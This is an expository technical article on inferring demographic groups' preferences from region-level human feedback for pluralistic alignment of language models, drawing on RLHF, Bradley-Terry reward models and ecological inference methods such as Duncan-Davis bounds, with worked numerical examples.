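# Recovering the preferences of demographic groups from regional feedback when aligning AI models

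## Background on regional feedback, demographic groups and pluralistic alignment

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. For language models, much of this work relies on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. People often disagree, and some of their disagreement correlates with age, religion, education or other traits. Pluralistic alignment, a branch of the field, tries to represent people who disagree without reducing their views to one average preference. Its methods often require developers to know what each demographic group prefers.

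Sometimes developers don't know which demographic group each person giving feedback belongs to. They may know only that 60 percent of the people in one region preferred the first of two answers, and that 35 percent did in another. This is regional feedback, meaning human judgments of model answers that are reported only as totals or percentages for each region. It still carries some information about groups, because regions differ in who lives there. How much it carries is a statistical question that political scientists have long faced with election returns.

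### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method for aligning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and practice on tasks with checkable results, but it is the main method for fitting a model to human preferences.

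The standard reward model uses a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed for paired comparisons. If answer 1 has reward r₁ and answer 2 has reward r₂, then

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The chance that one answer beats another is thus a logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a chance of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. The formula also converts a percentage into a reward gap. If a fraction p of people choose answer 1, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), or 0.41 for 60 percent and −0.62 for 35 percent. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Lambert regards the formula as a useful approximation of human preference that often works well.

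The last step rewards the language model for its answers and penalises it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours reward. This step can magnify a majority. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer 1 and the model at first gives both answers equally often. With these same preferences, the trained model gives answer 1 in 60 percent of cases when β = 1 and in 88 percent when β = 5.

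The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person who chooses. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat the people who judge answers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. If half of them always pick answer 1 and the other half always pick answer 2, the reward model gives the two answers equal scores, just as it would if everyone had chosen by coin toss.

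With more than two answers, Bradley-Terry training acts as a voting rule. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting rewards, it ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative, which is the rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. This rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Many developers discard even more information by recording only the majority's choice in each comparison, so a 51 percent win and a 95 percent win are recorded identically.

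The result also depends on who was asked. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield a score shaped by the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it also does not specify whose preferences count.

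### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

Representing people who disagree can mean several things, each of which places different demands on the data. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three aims that later work has largely adopted. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish these aims using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

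Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand the streets broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep cars where they are. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could find such answers by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If the minimum applies to the whole population, this requires only overall figures, but it can exclude views held mainly by small groups. For example, if a group makes up 5 percent of the population and 90 percent of its members hold a view that nobody else shares, overall support is 4.5 percent, and a 10 percent minimum would exclude the view. A developer who wants to include whatever is common within any group needs group support rates, the fraction of each group that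 prefers a given answer.

A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully follow a perspective that someone names. The perspective may be a value or school of thought, such as prioritizing access for people with limited mobility, whose content determines whether an answer is faithful. When the perspective is that of a demographic group, only the judgments of its members can show whether an answer is faithful, so group support rates are indispensable.

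Telling a model which group to answer for is a poor substitute for data on that group's opinions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model how someone from Russia would answer a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model assigned a probability of 73.9 percent to "morally unacceptable", an answer that only about 31 percent of Russian respondents had chosen. The researchers could detect the exaggeration by comparing the model's answer with the Russian figures, which a developer with no figures for a group could not do.

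A model satisfies distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If half the residents want broad expansion of the car-free streets, the model should favour it half the time. The target depends on which population is chosen. For a region, it is the region's choice share, the fraction of its feedback that favours one answer over another. Regional feedback supplies this directly, but it does not supply the group support rate, which is the target for a demographic group.

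A model that matches the preferences of a whole population may still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second choose option A. A model that assigns 20 percent to the first group and 80 percent to the second still reproduces the overall figure of 50 percent.

Groups are a common target. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature up to mid-October 2026 by aim and reference population. Of their 38 entries, 14 concern subgroups, and all 14 fall under steerable or distributional pluralism. Which groups deserve representation is a separate and partly moral question. Once a developer has chosen the groups, both steerable and distributional pluralism require group support rates.

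### Why feedback may exist only by region

The most common reason is that a published table leaves out the individual answers. One example is GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built by Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international survey programmes, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question and country, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose each option, out of those who answered the question. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41.2 percent of respondents in the United States chose the economy, as did 48.67 percent in Turkey and 83.08 percent in Russia.

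The researchers wanted to know whose opinions a language model reflects. The model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers thought the likely causes included the training text, which was mostly English, and the human feedback used in training, most of which came from North Americans.

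According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, each record contains a question, its answer options, the survey it came from, and the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option. There is no field for age, religion, sex or education. The interviewers questioned individuals, and the answers were aggregated by country afterwards. Durmus and colleagues needed one distribution per country to compare with the model's, but they admit that their country averages leave out "significant variability in opinions within a country".

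The number of regions is also modest. The processed version that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in *Demographic Pluralism* has 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question pairs. It covers 131 countries, but the average question has data from only about 14 of them. The data are survey answers, which can stand in for judgments of a model's answers only by analogy. Treating a survey question as a comparison requires picking one option and setting it against all the others.

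Privacy is another reason. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* that prompts and preferences can be intimate, and that most users are unwilling to share them. They add that collecting such data without users' explicit consent to training may breach the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or California's Consumer Privacy Act. They propose federated learning, in which the raw data stay on each user's device. The device trains a small model to pick the better of two answers, and a central server averages these models into a shared one.

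In that scheme, the server receives model parameters, so it holds no regional totals. A simpler system on the same principle would add up the votes from all devices in a region and send on only the sum, which would give its operator regional feedback in the strict sense. One version of the method sorts users into clusters by the similarity of their preferences, but these clusters need not match any demographic group.

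In other cases, no one collected demographic data. A company that logs which of two answers a user preferred, along with the user's approximate location, may have had no reason to ask about religion or schooling. It may also lack permission, because the GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief or political opinion, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

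Voting combines several of these features. Because the ballot is secret, officials publish choices only as precinct totals, although voter files and surveys may describe individual voters in detail. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) names voting as an interesting case for further work. A developer is in a similar position when it knows a good deal about its users but sees their preferences only in aggregate.

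### The accounting identity

Regional totals and group preferences have an exact relation, which takes only arithmetic to derive. Take one region and one pair of answers, and suppose that everyone gives one judgment and belongs to either group A or group B. Let n be the number of people who gave feedback, n_A and n_B the numbers in each group, and k_A and k_B the numbers in each group who prefer answer 1. The choice share of answer 1 is

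(k_A + k_B) / n.

Multiplying and dividing each term by the size of its group gives

choice share = (n_A / n) × (k_A / n_A) + (n_B / n) × (k_B / n_B).

The fractions n_A / n and n_B / n are the region's composition, the fraction of its feedback-givers who belong to each group. The fractions k_A / n_A and k_B / n_B are the group support rates in that region. The accounting identity is that, for any number of groups, a region's choice share equals the sum, over groups, of composition times group support rate.

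The same identity appears as a lemma in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), a paper on estimating how groups behave from data on areas. It holds exactly in finite samples, so it doesn't require a large number of people or a theory of how they choose. It does require each person to fall into exactly one group, so "women" and "people over 60" can't be added up as though they were separate. The composition must describe the people who gave feedback, who may differ from the region's residents. If some people submit many judgments, the weights must be shares of judgments instead of shares of people.

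Each region contributes one equation but, with two groups, two unknowns: the support rates of A and B in that region. A hundred regions would give a hundred equations and two hundred unknowns, so adding regions does not by itself determine the rates. Collecting more feedback within each region does not help either, since it only makes the same total more precise.

### An example with three regions

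A small invented example shows the difficulty and is simple enough to use in every later step. Three equally large regions have given feedback on the same two answers. The developer knows only each region's demographic makeup and the share of its choices that went to answer 1.

| Region | Group A | Group B | Choice share of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 45% |
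| 3 | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Write a₁ for the support rate of group A in region 1, b₁ for that of group B, and so on. The accounting identity then gives three equations in six unknowns:

0.1a₁ + 0.9b₁ = 0.35
0.3a₂ + 0.7b₂ = 0.45
0.6a₃ + 0.4b₃ = 0.60

To see what they imply for the groups as a whole, suppose that each region has 100 feedback-givers. Group A then has 10 + 30 + 60 = 100 members, one third of the people, and group B has 200. Answer 1 has 35 + 45 + 60 = 140 supporters. If a and b are the overall support rates of the two groups, 100a + 200b = 140, or

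a + 2b = 1.4.

Across all 300 people, 46.7 percent prefer answer 1. A single Bradley-Terry reward model would therefore score answer 2 higher by 0.13 points, regardless of how preferences differ between groups.

Answer 1 does better in regions where group A is more numerous, but this doesn't show that A's members like it, because the members of group B may also differ from one region to the next. Statisticians call inferring individuals' preferences from regional patterns in this way the ecological fallacy.

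Suppose that 70 percent of A prefers answer 1 in every region. Then B's support must be about 31 percent in region 1, 34 percent in region 2 and 45 percent in region 3, and b is 0.35. If instead only 40 percent of A prefers answer 1 in every region, B's support must be about 34 percent in region 1, 47 percent in region 2 and 90 percent in region 3, and b is 0.5. The second pattern may look less likely, but both reproduce the table exactly, so the table alone does not show which answer group A prefers. A model built for group A should favour answer 1 in the first case and answer 2 in the second.

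## Establishing who gave the feedback in each region

In the three-region example, each region's composition was known. Many developers don't have that information. They may have, for example, only a log of choices by region, with no count of how many came from each group. The group sizes are then also unknown, so the same regional totals fit a much wider range of group preferences.

### What totals leave open when composition is unknown

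Suppose the developer has only the three choice shares of 35, 45 and 60 percent. To make the task easier, suppose also that each group's support rate is the same in every region, so regions differ only in how many members of each group gave feedback. Each row below reproduces the three shares exactly.

| Support in A | Support in B | A's share of region 1 | A's share of region 2 | A's share of region 3 |
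|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 35% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 40% |

The top row has the composition from the earlier table. The bottom row is the same case with the groups' names swapped, so A's members reject the answer they favour in the top row.

A support rate is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its exact value. Neither group's rate is identified here. A million more judgments from each region would confirm the three choice shares to several decimal places, but all four rows would still fit them.

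Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014), in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, proved a general version of this result. They study populations that mix a few types of people in unobserved proportions, and assume that some observed variable, such as geography, changes the proportions without changing how each type behaves. With two types, two numbers remain free. This is because, in the example, three regions give three equations in five unknowns (two support rates and three compositions), and each further region adds one equation and one unknown. With J types, J(J − 1) numbers can remain free, which is six for three types and twelve for four.

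Asking more questions does not remove this ambiguity. Once the developer guesses group A's share of regions 1 and 3, they can calculate both groups' support rates on every question. A different guess gives different rates that fit the answers to every question equally well, as long as every rate and share stays between 0 and 100 percent.

The totals do limit the possible support rates and compositions. Each region's choice share is a weighted average of the two groups' support rates, so one group must support answer 1 at 60 percent or more and the other at 35 percent or less. Region 2's share is also 40 percent of the way from region 1's to region 3's, so its composition must be too, as it is in every row. The developer can use a second question to test whether there are only two groups, with the same support rates in every region. If region 2 lay halfway between the others on that question,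 either there are more than two groups or their support rates vary by region. But no such test can show which group is, say, the religious one or the older one.

Henry and colleagues contrast their problem with ecological inference, which estimates how groups behave from data on areas when the analyst knows the proportion of each group in each area. In their problem, the analyst doesn't know these proportions. Finding them turns the problem into ecological inference, which is easier.

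### Whether a different kind of feedback would help

Individual records without group labels have a similar weakness. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers an unlimited number of people who each compare one pair of answers. Suppose half of them score answers one way and the other half give each answer the negative of that score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people in the first half pick an answer with probability p, people in the second half pick it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50 percent for every pair, however strongly the two halves disagree.

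One remedy is to collect many varied comparisons from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, but the number of comparisons must grow with the number of weights. The method also requires knowing which choices came from the same person, and regional totals omit this information.

The other remedy is to offer three answers at a time. Suppose half of the people give three answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Choices between any two answers still split evenly. When people choose among all three, however, the extended Bradley-Terry formula gives shares of 44, 12 and 44 percent, whereas people with no preference would choose each answer a third of the time. The middle answer's low share therefore reveals the split. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem that such choices identify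 the whole distribution of preferences under this kind of reward formula, provided that the answers' features vary enough and the answers people see are unrelated to their preferences. The theorem needs only one choice per person, so three-way choices could in principle reveal the distribution even when only totals are available.

The practical gain from three-way choices was modest. In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, the researchers trained a set of models on one choice per user. They then measured accuracy for each type using the model that suited it best. With three-way choices, accuracy was 58.4 percent for both opposed types, compared with 51.5 and 55.0 percent for pairs. Training on the true type labels gave 76.0 and 77.3 percent.

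Even a perfect result would describe types of people without demographic labels, because people's demographic groups can't be determined from their choices alone. People of one type may come from every age group and religion. A developer who wants the preferences of a particular demographic group therefore still needs either the demographic composition of each region or demographic labels for the people who gave feedback.

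### How a good overall fit hides errors within groups

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the point to RLHF. It argues that when groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot identify both the groups' sizes and their preferences, however large the sample.

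The paper supports this with two simulations, in which two groups judge answers by five attributes and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. In one, the groups' preferences conflict strongly, and a single reward model fitted to the pooled choices gave all five attributes weights close to zero, so it predicted a nearly even split for most pairs. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predictions and true values, was 0.008 for the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the model's predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the overall share and about 25 for the groups' own shares.

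The other simulation varied how much the groups' preferences differed. As the differences grew, the ratio of the error within groups to the pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32. A good overall fit was therefore a reliable sign of a good fit to each group only when the groups nearly agreed.

The groups are invented, so the figures don't show how often real groups conflict this sharply. A single reward model would fail opposed groups even if the developer knew their exact sizes, because one set of scores cannot match two opposite sets of preferences. The simulations therefore show that a low training error proves little, while the support for the claim about identification comes from the algebra. The paper's proposals include having researchers disclose group composition.

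Errors can also cancel completely, as when the model imagined by Wu and Bodhwani reverses two groups' support rates of 80 and 20 percent. This happens only if the groups are the same size. In a region where the first group makes up 90 percent of the people, true support would be 74 percent, but the reversed model would predict 26 percent. A developer can catch this error by comparing such predictions with the choice shares in several regions where the groups differ in size, but calculating the predictions requires knowing each region's composition.

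### Where composition figures come from

The obvious source of demographic data for each region is a census. According to Redistricting Data Hub, an American provider of data for redrawing electoral districts, US census counts give the race, ethnicity and language of the residents of each block, the smallest census area. The counts include no data on individuals or on how people voted. A separate census survey covers income, education and poverty.

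Census areas rarely match the regions in which feedback arrives, so analysts have to convert data from one to the other. For a test on North Carolina's voting precincts, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* combines the state's list of registered voters with census estimates of age, income and education. The Census Bureau publishes these estimates for groups of blocks, so the researchers divided each estimate among the blocks in proportion to population, then added up the blocks in each precinct. If 300 of the 1,000 people in a group of blocks have degrees, a block with 100 people is assigned 30 graduates, although the true number may differ if the block contains a university or a retirement home.

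For survey data, the best source is the survey's own file of respondents. *Demographic Pluralism*, by Wu and colleagues, used such files from the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey to find how demographic groups within each country had answered the questions in GlobalOpinionQA. It obtained figures for 724,395 of the 917,876 combinations of question and group it needed, or 78.9 percent. The rest belonged to 17 countries with no public file. A respondent file gives both the exact composition of the sample and each person's answers, so a developer who has one can calculate group support rates directly. Composition data from outside sources therefore matter most where no such file has been released.

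Platform records describe the people who gave feedback more directly. A company may ask for age or education at registration and then count the members of each group among its active users. If only some users fill in the form, the count covers only those users. When the company has names and addresses but no group labels, it can estimate race or ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname belong to group A, and A's members are three times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood. Then a person with that surname who lives there has a 75 percent chance of belonging to A, provided that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. The company can add up these probabilities over everyone who gave feedback in a region to estimate how many of them belong to each group.

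Decter-Frain, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Comparing Methods for Estimating Demographics in Racially Polarized Voting Analyses*, treat the choice of demographic data source as one of several decisions whose effects carry through to estimates of how racial groups vote. They compare two versions of the surname method with census figures for citizens of voting age, and combine each with two methods of ecological inference. For many groups a developer has no such choice, because surnames reveal little about schooling and the US census does not ask about religion.

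### Separate totals and joint counts

Statistical offices often publish one table for age and another for religion. A developer interested in religious people over 60 needs the joint count, the number of people who are both, which can't be worked out from the separate totals. If 30 percent of a region's people are over 60 and 50 percent are religious, the share who are both could be anything from 0 to 30 percent.

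A common shortcut for estimating how many people are both older and religious is to multiply the two groups' shares of the population. In a region where 30 percent of people are older and 50 percent are religious, this gives 15 percent. The estimate is correct only if older people are exactly as likely to be religious as younger ones. If five in six older people are religious, the true share is 25 percent, and the shortcut misses 40 percent of the group.

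Wu and colleagues took this shortcut to build groups for 131 countries, because few countries publish joint counts in a common form. They note that it "does not recover exact intersectional prevalence". For Belgium, they combined age and sex with education and religion to build groups for a question about Germany's influence in the European Union. In the resulting table, 46 percent of Christian men aged 15 to 64 have a university-level education. The method applies one national education total to every age, so the figure for Christian men aged 65 or over is also 46 percent, although higher education expanded greatly during their lifetimes.

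Multiplication also produces combinations that are impossible or hardly exist. Wu and colleagues first removed the impossible ones, then asked a language model to remove the implausible ones, which together cut 2.79 million candidate groups to about 918,000. In the Belgian example, the remaining groups include no Muslims who have a university-level education or are aged 65 or over. By the multiplication rule, Muslims aged 15 to 64 with a university-level education would make up about 2 percent of the population. The researchers warn that the filter can exclude real minorities.

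These weights did limited harm in their study because it used them only to average a language model's predictions, and giving every group equal weight worked better. Inferring group preferences from regional feedback depends far more on each region's demographic composition. If a group's recorded share is zero, it drops out of the accounting identity, and its members' choices are attributed to other groups.

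If a national survey records both age and religion, statisticians can take its table of age by religion and rescale it until it matches each region's separate totals. This assumes that the association between age and religion is equally strong everywhere, which is a milder assumption than independence. Without such a survey, the developer can use broader groups, such as all religious people, whose size the separate totals give. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, an estimate for a broad group cannot be used as an estimate for a narrower group within it.

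Comparing countries also makes it harder to define groups consistently. Wu and colleagues took age and sex data from the CIA World Factbook, which uses age bands of 15 to 64 and 65 or over, while opinion surveys usually question only adults. Their education data came from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and cover people aged 25 to 64. An international classification makes levels of schooling roughly comparable, but ethnic groups differ from one country to the next. If "group A" is defined differently in each region, a single support rate for it has no clear meaning. Merging categories until they match everywhere loses detail, while analysing each country separately leaves fewer regions from which to estimate each group's preferences.

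### Residents who give no feedback

Even a perfect census describes residents, who can differ greatly from the people who take part. *A Reply to Zax's (2002) Critique of Grofman and Migalski (1988)* (Grofman and Barreto, 2009) shows this for the 2001 Los Angeles mayoral runoff.

Of every 100 Latino adults in the city, 59 were not citizens, 12 were eligible but unregistered, and 29 were registered to vote. For white adults the figures were 9, 14 and 77. The city had more Latino adults than white adults (1.11 million to 0.93 million) but fewer Latino registered voters than white ones (323,000 to 718,000). Feedback on AI models is filtered in a similar way, because some residents have no internet access, some who have it never use the product, and many users never rate an answer.

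Grofman and Barreto estimated how Latinos voted by regression, which fits a line to precinct results and extends it to a precinct with only Latino voters. When they measured each precinct's Latino share among adult residents, they estimated that 75 percent of Latinos voted for Villaraigosa. A *Los Angeles Times* exit poll put the figure at 88 percent. When they used registered voters, who are closer to the actual electorate, the estimate rose to 99 percent or more. The exit poll is itself a sample and left out absentee voters, but the two estimates differed from it by more than ten points in opposite directions, so the choice of population can greatly change the result. The estimates for non-Latinos barely changed, staying at 34 percent, compared with 31 percent in the exit poll.

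The three-region example shows how unequal participation causes such errors. Suppose each region has 1,000 residents, and 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B prefer answer 1 in every region. If everyone gave feedback, the shares choosing answer 1 would be 35, 45 and 60 percent, as before. Now suppose that 20 percent of B's members respond but only 10 percent of A's.

| Region | Residents in A | Responses | For answer 1 | For answer 2 | Choice share of answer 1 |
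|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 190 | 62 | 128 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 300 | 170 | 66 | 104 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 600 | 140 | 72 | 68 | 51.4% |

In region 3, group A's 600 members send 60 responses, 48 of which favour answer 1, and group B's 400 members send 80, 24 of which favour answer 1. Group A therefore makes up 60 percent of the residents but 43 percent of the people who give feedback. In region 1, it makes up 10 percent of the residents and about 5 percent of the people who give feedback. In region 2, those shares are 30 percent and 18 percent.

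An analyst who regresses the choice shares on the resident shares estimates support of about 66 percent in A and 28 percent in B. B's estimate is nearly right, but A's is 14 points too low. On the Bradley-Terry scale, A's preference for answer 1 shrinks from 1.39 to 0.67. The mistake mainly affects A, the group that responds less, because the analyst attributes some of B's judgments to A's members. Using the shares of feedback-givers instead gives exactly the true values, 80 and 30 percent. The same error arises if A's members respond as often as B's but rate half as many answers each.

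### Checks that would expose the error

Goodness of fit would not expose this error, because the fitted line passes within one percentage point of all three choice shares. The data curve slightly because the gap between A's share of residents and its share of feedback is widest in mixed regions. With three regions, each would need about 8,000 responses before the curve reached twice its standard error. Even then, the curve could reflect preferences that vary by region.

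A better check is to compare the number of responses with the number of residents in each region. In the example, responses per 1,000 residents fall from 190 to 170 to 140 as A's share rises, which suggests that A's members respond less often. Grofman and Barreto similarly plotted turnout against the Latino share of each precinct. Many developers can make this comparison because they know how many judgments came from each region, even when they know nothing about who made them.

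The counts can also correct the estimate. Grofman and Barreto defend the double-equation method, which treats not responding as a third outcome beside the two answers. The analyst uses each answer's votes per 1,000 residents instead of its share of the votes. For answer 1, these are 62, 66 and 72, which lie on a straight line that reaches 80 in a region with only A's members and 60 in a region with only B's. For answer 2, they are 128, 104 and 68, and the line reaches 20 for A and 140 for B. A therefore favors answer 1 by 80 votes to 20, and B favors answer 2 by 140 to 60. This recovers the true rates of support for answer 1, which are 80 percent in A and 30 percent in B.

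In Los Angeles, the double-equation method raised the estimate of Latino support from 75 to 77 percent when the composition figures were based on adult residents. When they were based on registered voters, the method gave 91 percent, close to the exit poll's 88. For non-Latinos, the method with registered-voter figures was slightly less accurate than simple regression, estimating 26 percent support when the poll found 31. The method thus worked well for Latinos when the composition figures already excluded most people who could not vote, but it did little to correct the estimate when those people were included.

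It also assumes that each group responds at the same rate in every region. The response counts in the example would be the same if both groups responded at 19 percent in region 1, 17 percent in region 2 and 14 percent in region 3. Each group's share of respondents in a region would then match its share of residents, and the analyst's original estimates would need no correction for turnout. Inferring who responded from regional counts is another ecological inference problem, since regional counts alone do not determine each group's response rate.

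Studies that count non-participants in the outcome must interpret it as a mix of preference and participation. In an example from the 1968 US presidential election, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* measures votes for the segregationist George Wallace as a share of all adults of voting age. Black turnout in the South lagged behind white turnout, so a low figure for Black adults partly reflects people who did not vote for anyone. Likewise, a low rate of support per resident can mean that a group dislikes an answer or that it seldom gives feedback.

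The most reliable check is to ask a random sample of the people who gave feedback which group they belong to. The tally can be anonymous because it doesn't require a record of their choices. In region 3, it would find about 43 percent in A, compared with 60 percent of residents. With a sample of 100 people, the standard error is about 5 points, so this 17-point difference would be easy to detect. People who skip the question could distort the tally, but it measures the people who gave feedback rather than all residents. If a developer cannot run a tally, repeating the analysis with several sources of data on group composition at least shows how much the result depends on the source.

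None of these checks detects whether people's preferences affect how likely they are to give feedback. If 80 percent of A's members prefer answer 1, and they are twice as likely to give feedback as the other members, then 89 percent of A's feedback-givers prefer it. Even with an exact count of each group's feedback-givers, a developer would at best recover the 89 percent.

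## Limits on each group's preference that need no further assumption

If the developer knows how many members of each group gave feedback in each region, the accounting identity limits each group's support rate, whatever people's reasons for their choices. In the three-region example, between 20 and 100 percent of group A must prefer answer 1, and between 20 and 60 percent of group B. Statisticians call these limits Duncan-Davis bounds, after Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis, who published the idea in 1953.

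### Deriving the bounds

Region 1 has 10 feedback-givers in group A and 90 in group B, and 35 of the 100 chose answer 1. At most ten of those 35 belong to A, so between 25 and 35 belong to B. B's support rate for answer 1 is therefore between 25/90 and 35/90, or about 28 to 39 percent. A's rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the 35 might include all of its members or none.

For the general formula, let x be a group's share of the region, y the choice share, s the group's support rate and t the support rate of everyone else. The accounting identity is y = xs + (1 − x)t, so

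s = (y − (1 − x)t) / x.

The unknown t lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible s, and setting it to 0 gives the highest. Since s must also lie between 0 and 1,

max(0, (y − (1 − x)) / x) ≤ s ≤ min(1, y / x).

| Region | Group A's share | Choice share of answer 1 | Support in A | Support in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0–100% | 28–39% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 0–100% | 21–64% |
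| 3 | 60% | 60% | 33–100% | 0–100% |

Adding the numbers of people across regions gives the overall bounds. Group A has at least 0 + 0 + 20 = 20 supporters and at most 10 + 30 + 60 = 100, out of 100 members. Group B has at least 25 + 15 + 0 = 40 and at most 35 + 45 + 40 = 120, out of 200.

The two groups can't both be at the top of their ranges, because their overall support rates must satisfy a + 2b = 1.4. If all of A prefers answer 1, only 20 percent of B does, so support is 80 points higher in A. If 20 percent of A prefers it, 60 percent of B does, so support is 40 points lower in A. We therefore can't tell from the regional figures alone which group likes answer 1 more.

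Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them fits the data, so no method can narrow them using the same totals alone. Their proof takes a weighted average of the two extreme cases in each region. The average still satisfies every accounting identity, and changing the weights produces any value between the extremes. Economists call such a quantity partially identified, because even unlimited data would confine it to a range without fixing its value.

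More regions would not narrow the bounds for region 1 either, because without an assumption that links regions, what happens in one place puts no limit on group support in another. Dividing the same people into smaller regions can help, however. If the developer had only the combined totals for all 300 people, the bounds would be 0 to 100 percent for A and 20 to 70 percent for B. Developers therefore have reason to ask for the finest breakdown that a data provider will release. *Regressions, Short and Long* (Cross and Manski, 2000) studies what can be learned about groups by combining two separate sources, one on outcomes and one on composition.

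The bounds depend on correct composition figures. In the earlier example of unequal participation, A made up 60 percent of region 3's residents but 43 percent of its feedback-givers, and 51.4 percent of the feedback favoured answer 1. The residents' figure gives bounds of 19 to 86 percent for A's support, whereas the correct figure of 43 percent gives 0 to 100. Manski (2018) points out in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* that if the developer knows only a minimum for a group's share, the formula still works with that minimum. In the original example, A's support in region 3 is at least 20 percent if the developer knows only that A is at least half of the region, compared with at least 33 percent if the developer knows that A's share is 60 percent.

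### Which groups get narrow bounds

Within a region, the number of supporters in group A can vary by as much as the smallest of four counts: the members of A, the members of B, the people who chose answer 1 and the people who chose answer 2. In the example this is 10 in region 1, 30 in region 2 and 40 in region 3, or 80 in total. This total equals 80 percent of group A's members and 40 percent of group B's, so A's bounds are twice as wide as B's.

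If a group is smaller than both camps of opinion in a region, that region's totals place no limits on the group's preference. *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces Duncan and Davis's example of 409,853 women employed in Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. The totals imply that between 1.6 and 8.8 percent of the white women were domestic workers, but for nonwhite women the range is 0 to 100 percent.

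Spreading a group evenly across regions has the same effect. If A made up a third of every region and 47 percent of each region chose answer 1, A's bounds would be 0 to 100 percent everywhere, even though A has as many members as before. This is a serious limitation for country-level data such as GlobalOpinionQA. If a religious minority makes up 5 percent of every country, the bounds give no information about its preference on any question where both answers have more than 5 percent support in every country.

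Regions made up almost entirely of one group are the most informative. If A made up 95 percent of a region where 60 percent of people chose answer 1, between 58 and 63 percent of A's members there would have chosen it. Regions where nearly everyone gives the same answer are also informative. If only 5 percent of people in an evenly mixed region chose answer 1, at most 10 percent of each group there could have chosen it.

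### Whether some values within the bounds are likelier

Maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, selects the support rates that make the observed total most probable. Applied to these totals, it favours an extreme case for a reason that has nothing to do with A's opinions. Suppose everyone in region 1 has a 35 percent chance of choosing answer 1. The probability of exactly 35 supporters is then 8.3 percent. If instead A's ten members are certain to choose it and B's members each have a 28 percent chance, the probability rises to 9.4 percent, because fewer people choose at random and the total varies less.

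Forcina (2025), in *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference*, shows that this happens with any number of groups and answers. For a single region, the likelihood peaks at extreme tables, where group and answer are as strongly associated as the totals allow. Forcina concludes that inferring group behaviour from one region's totals is "essentially impossible".

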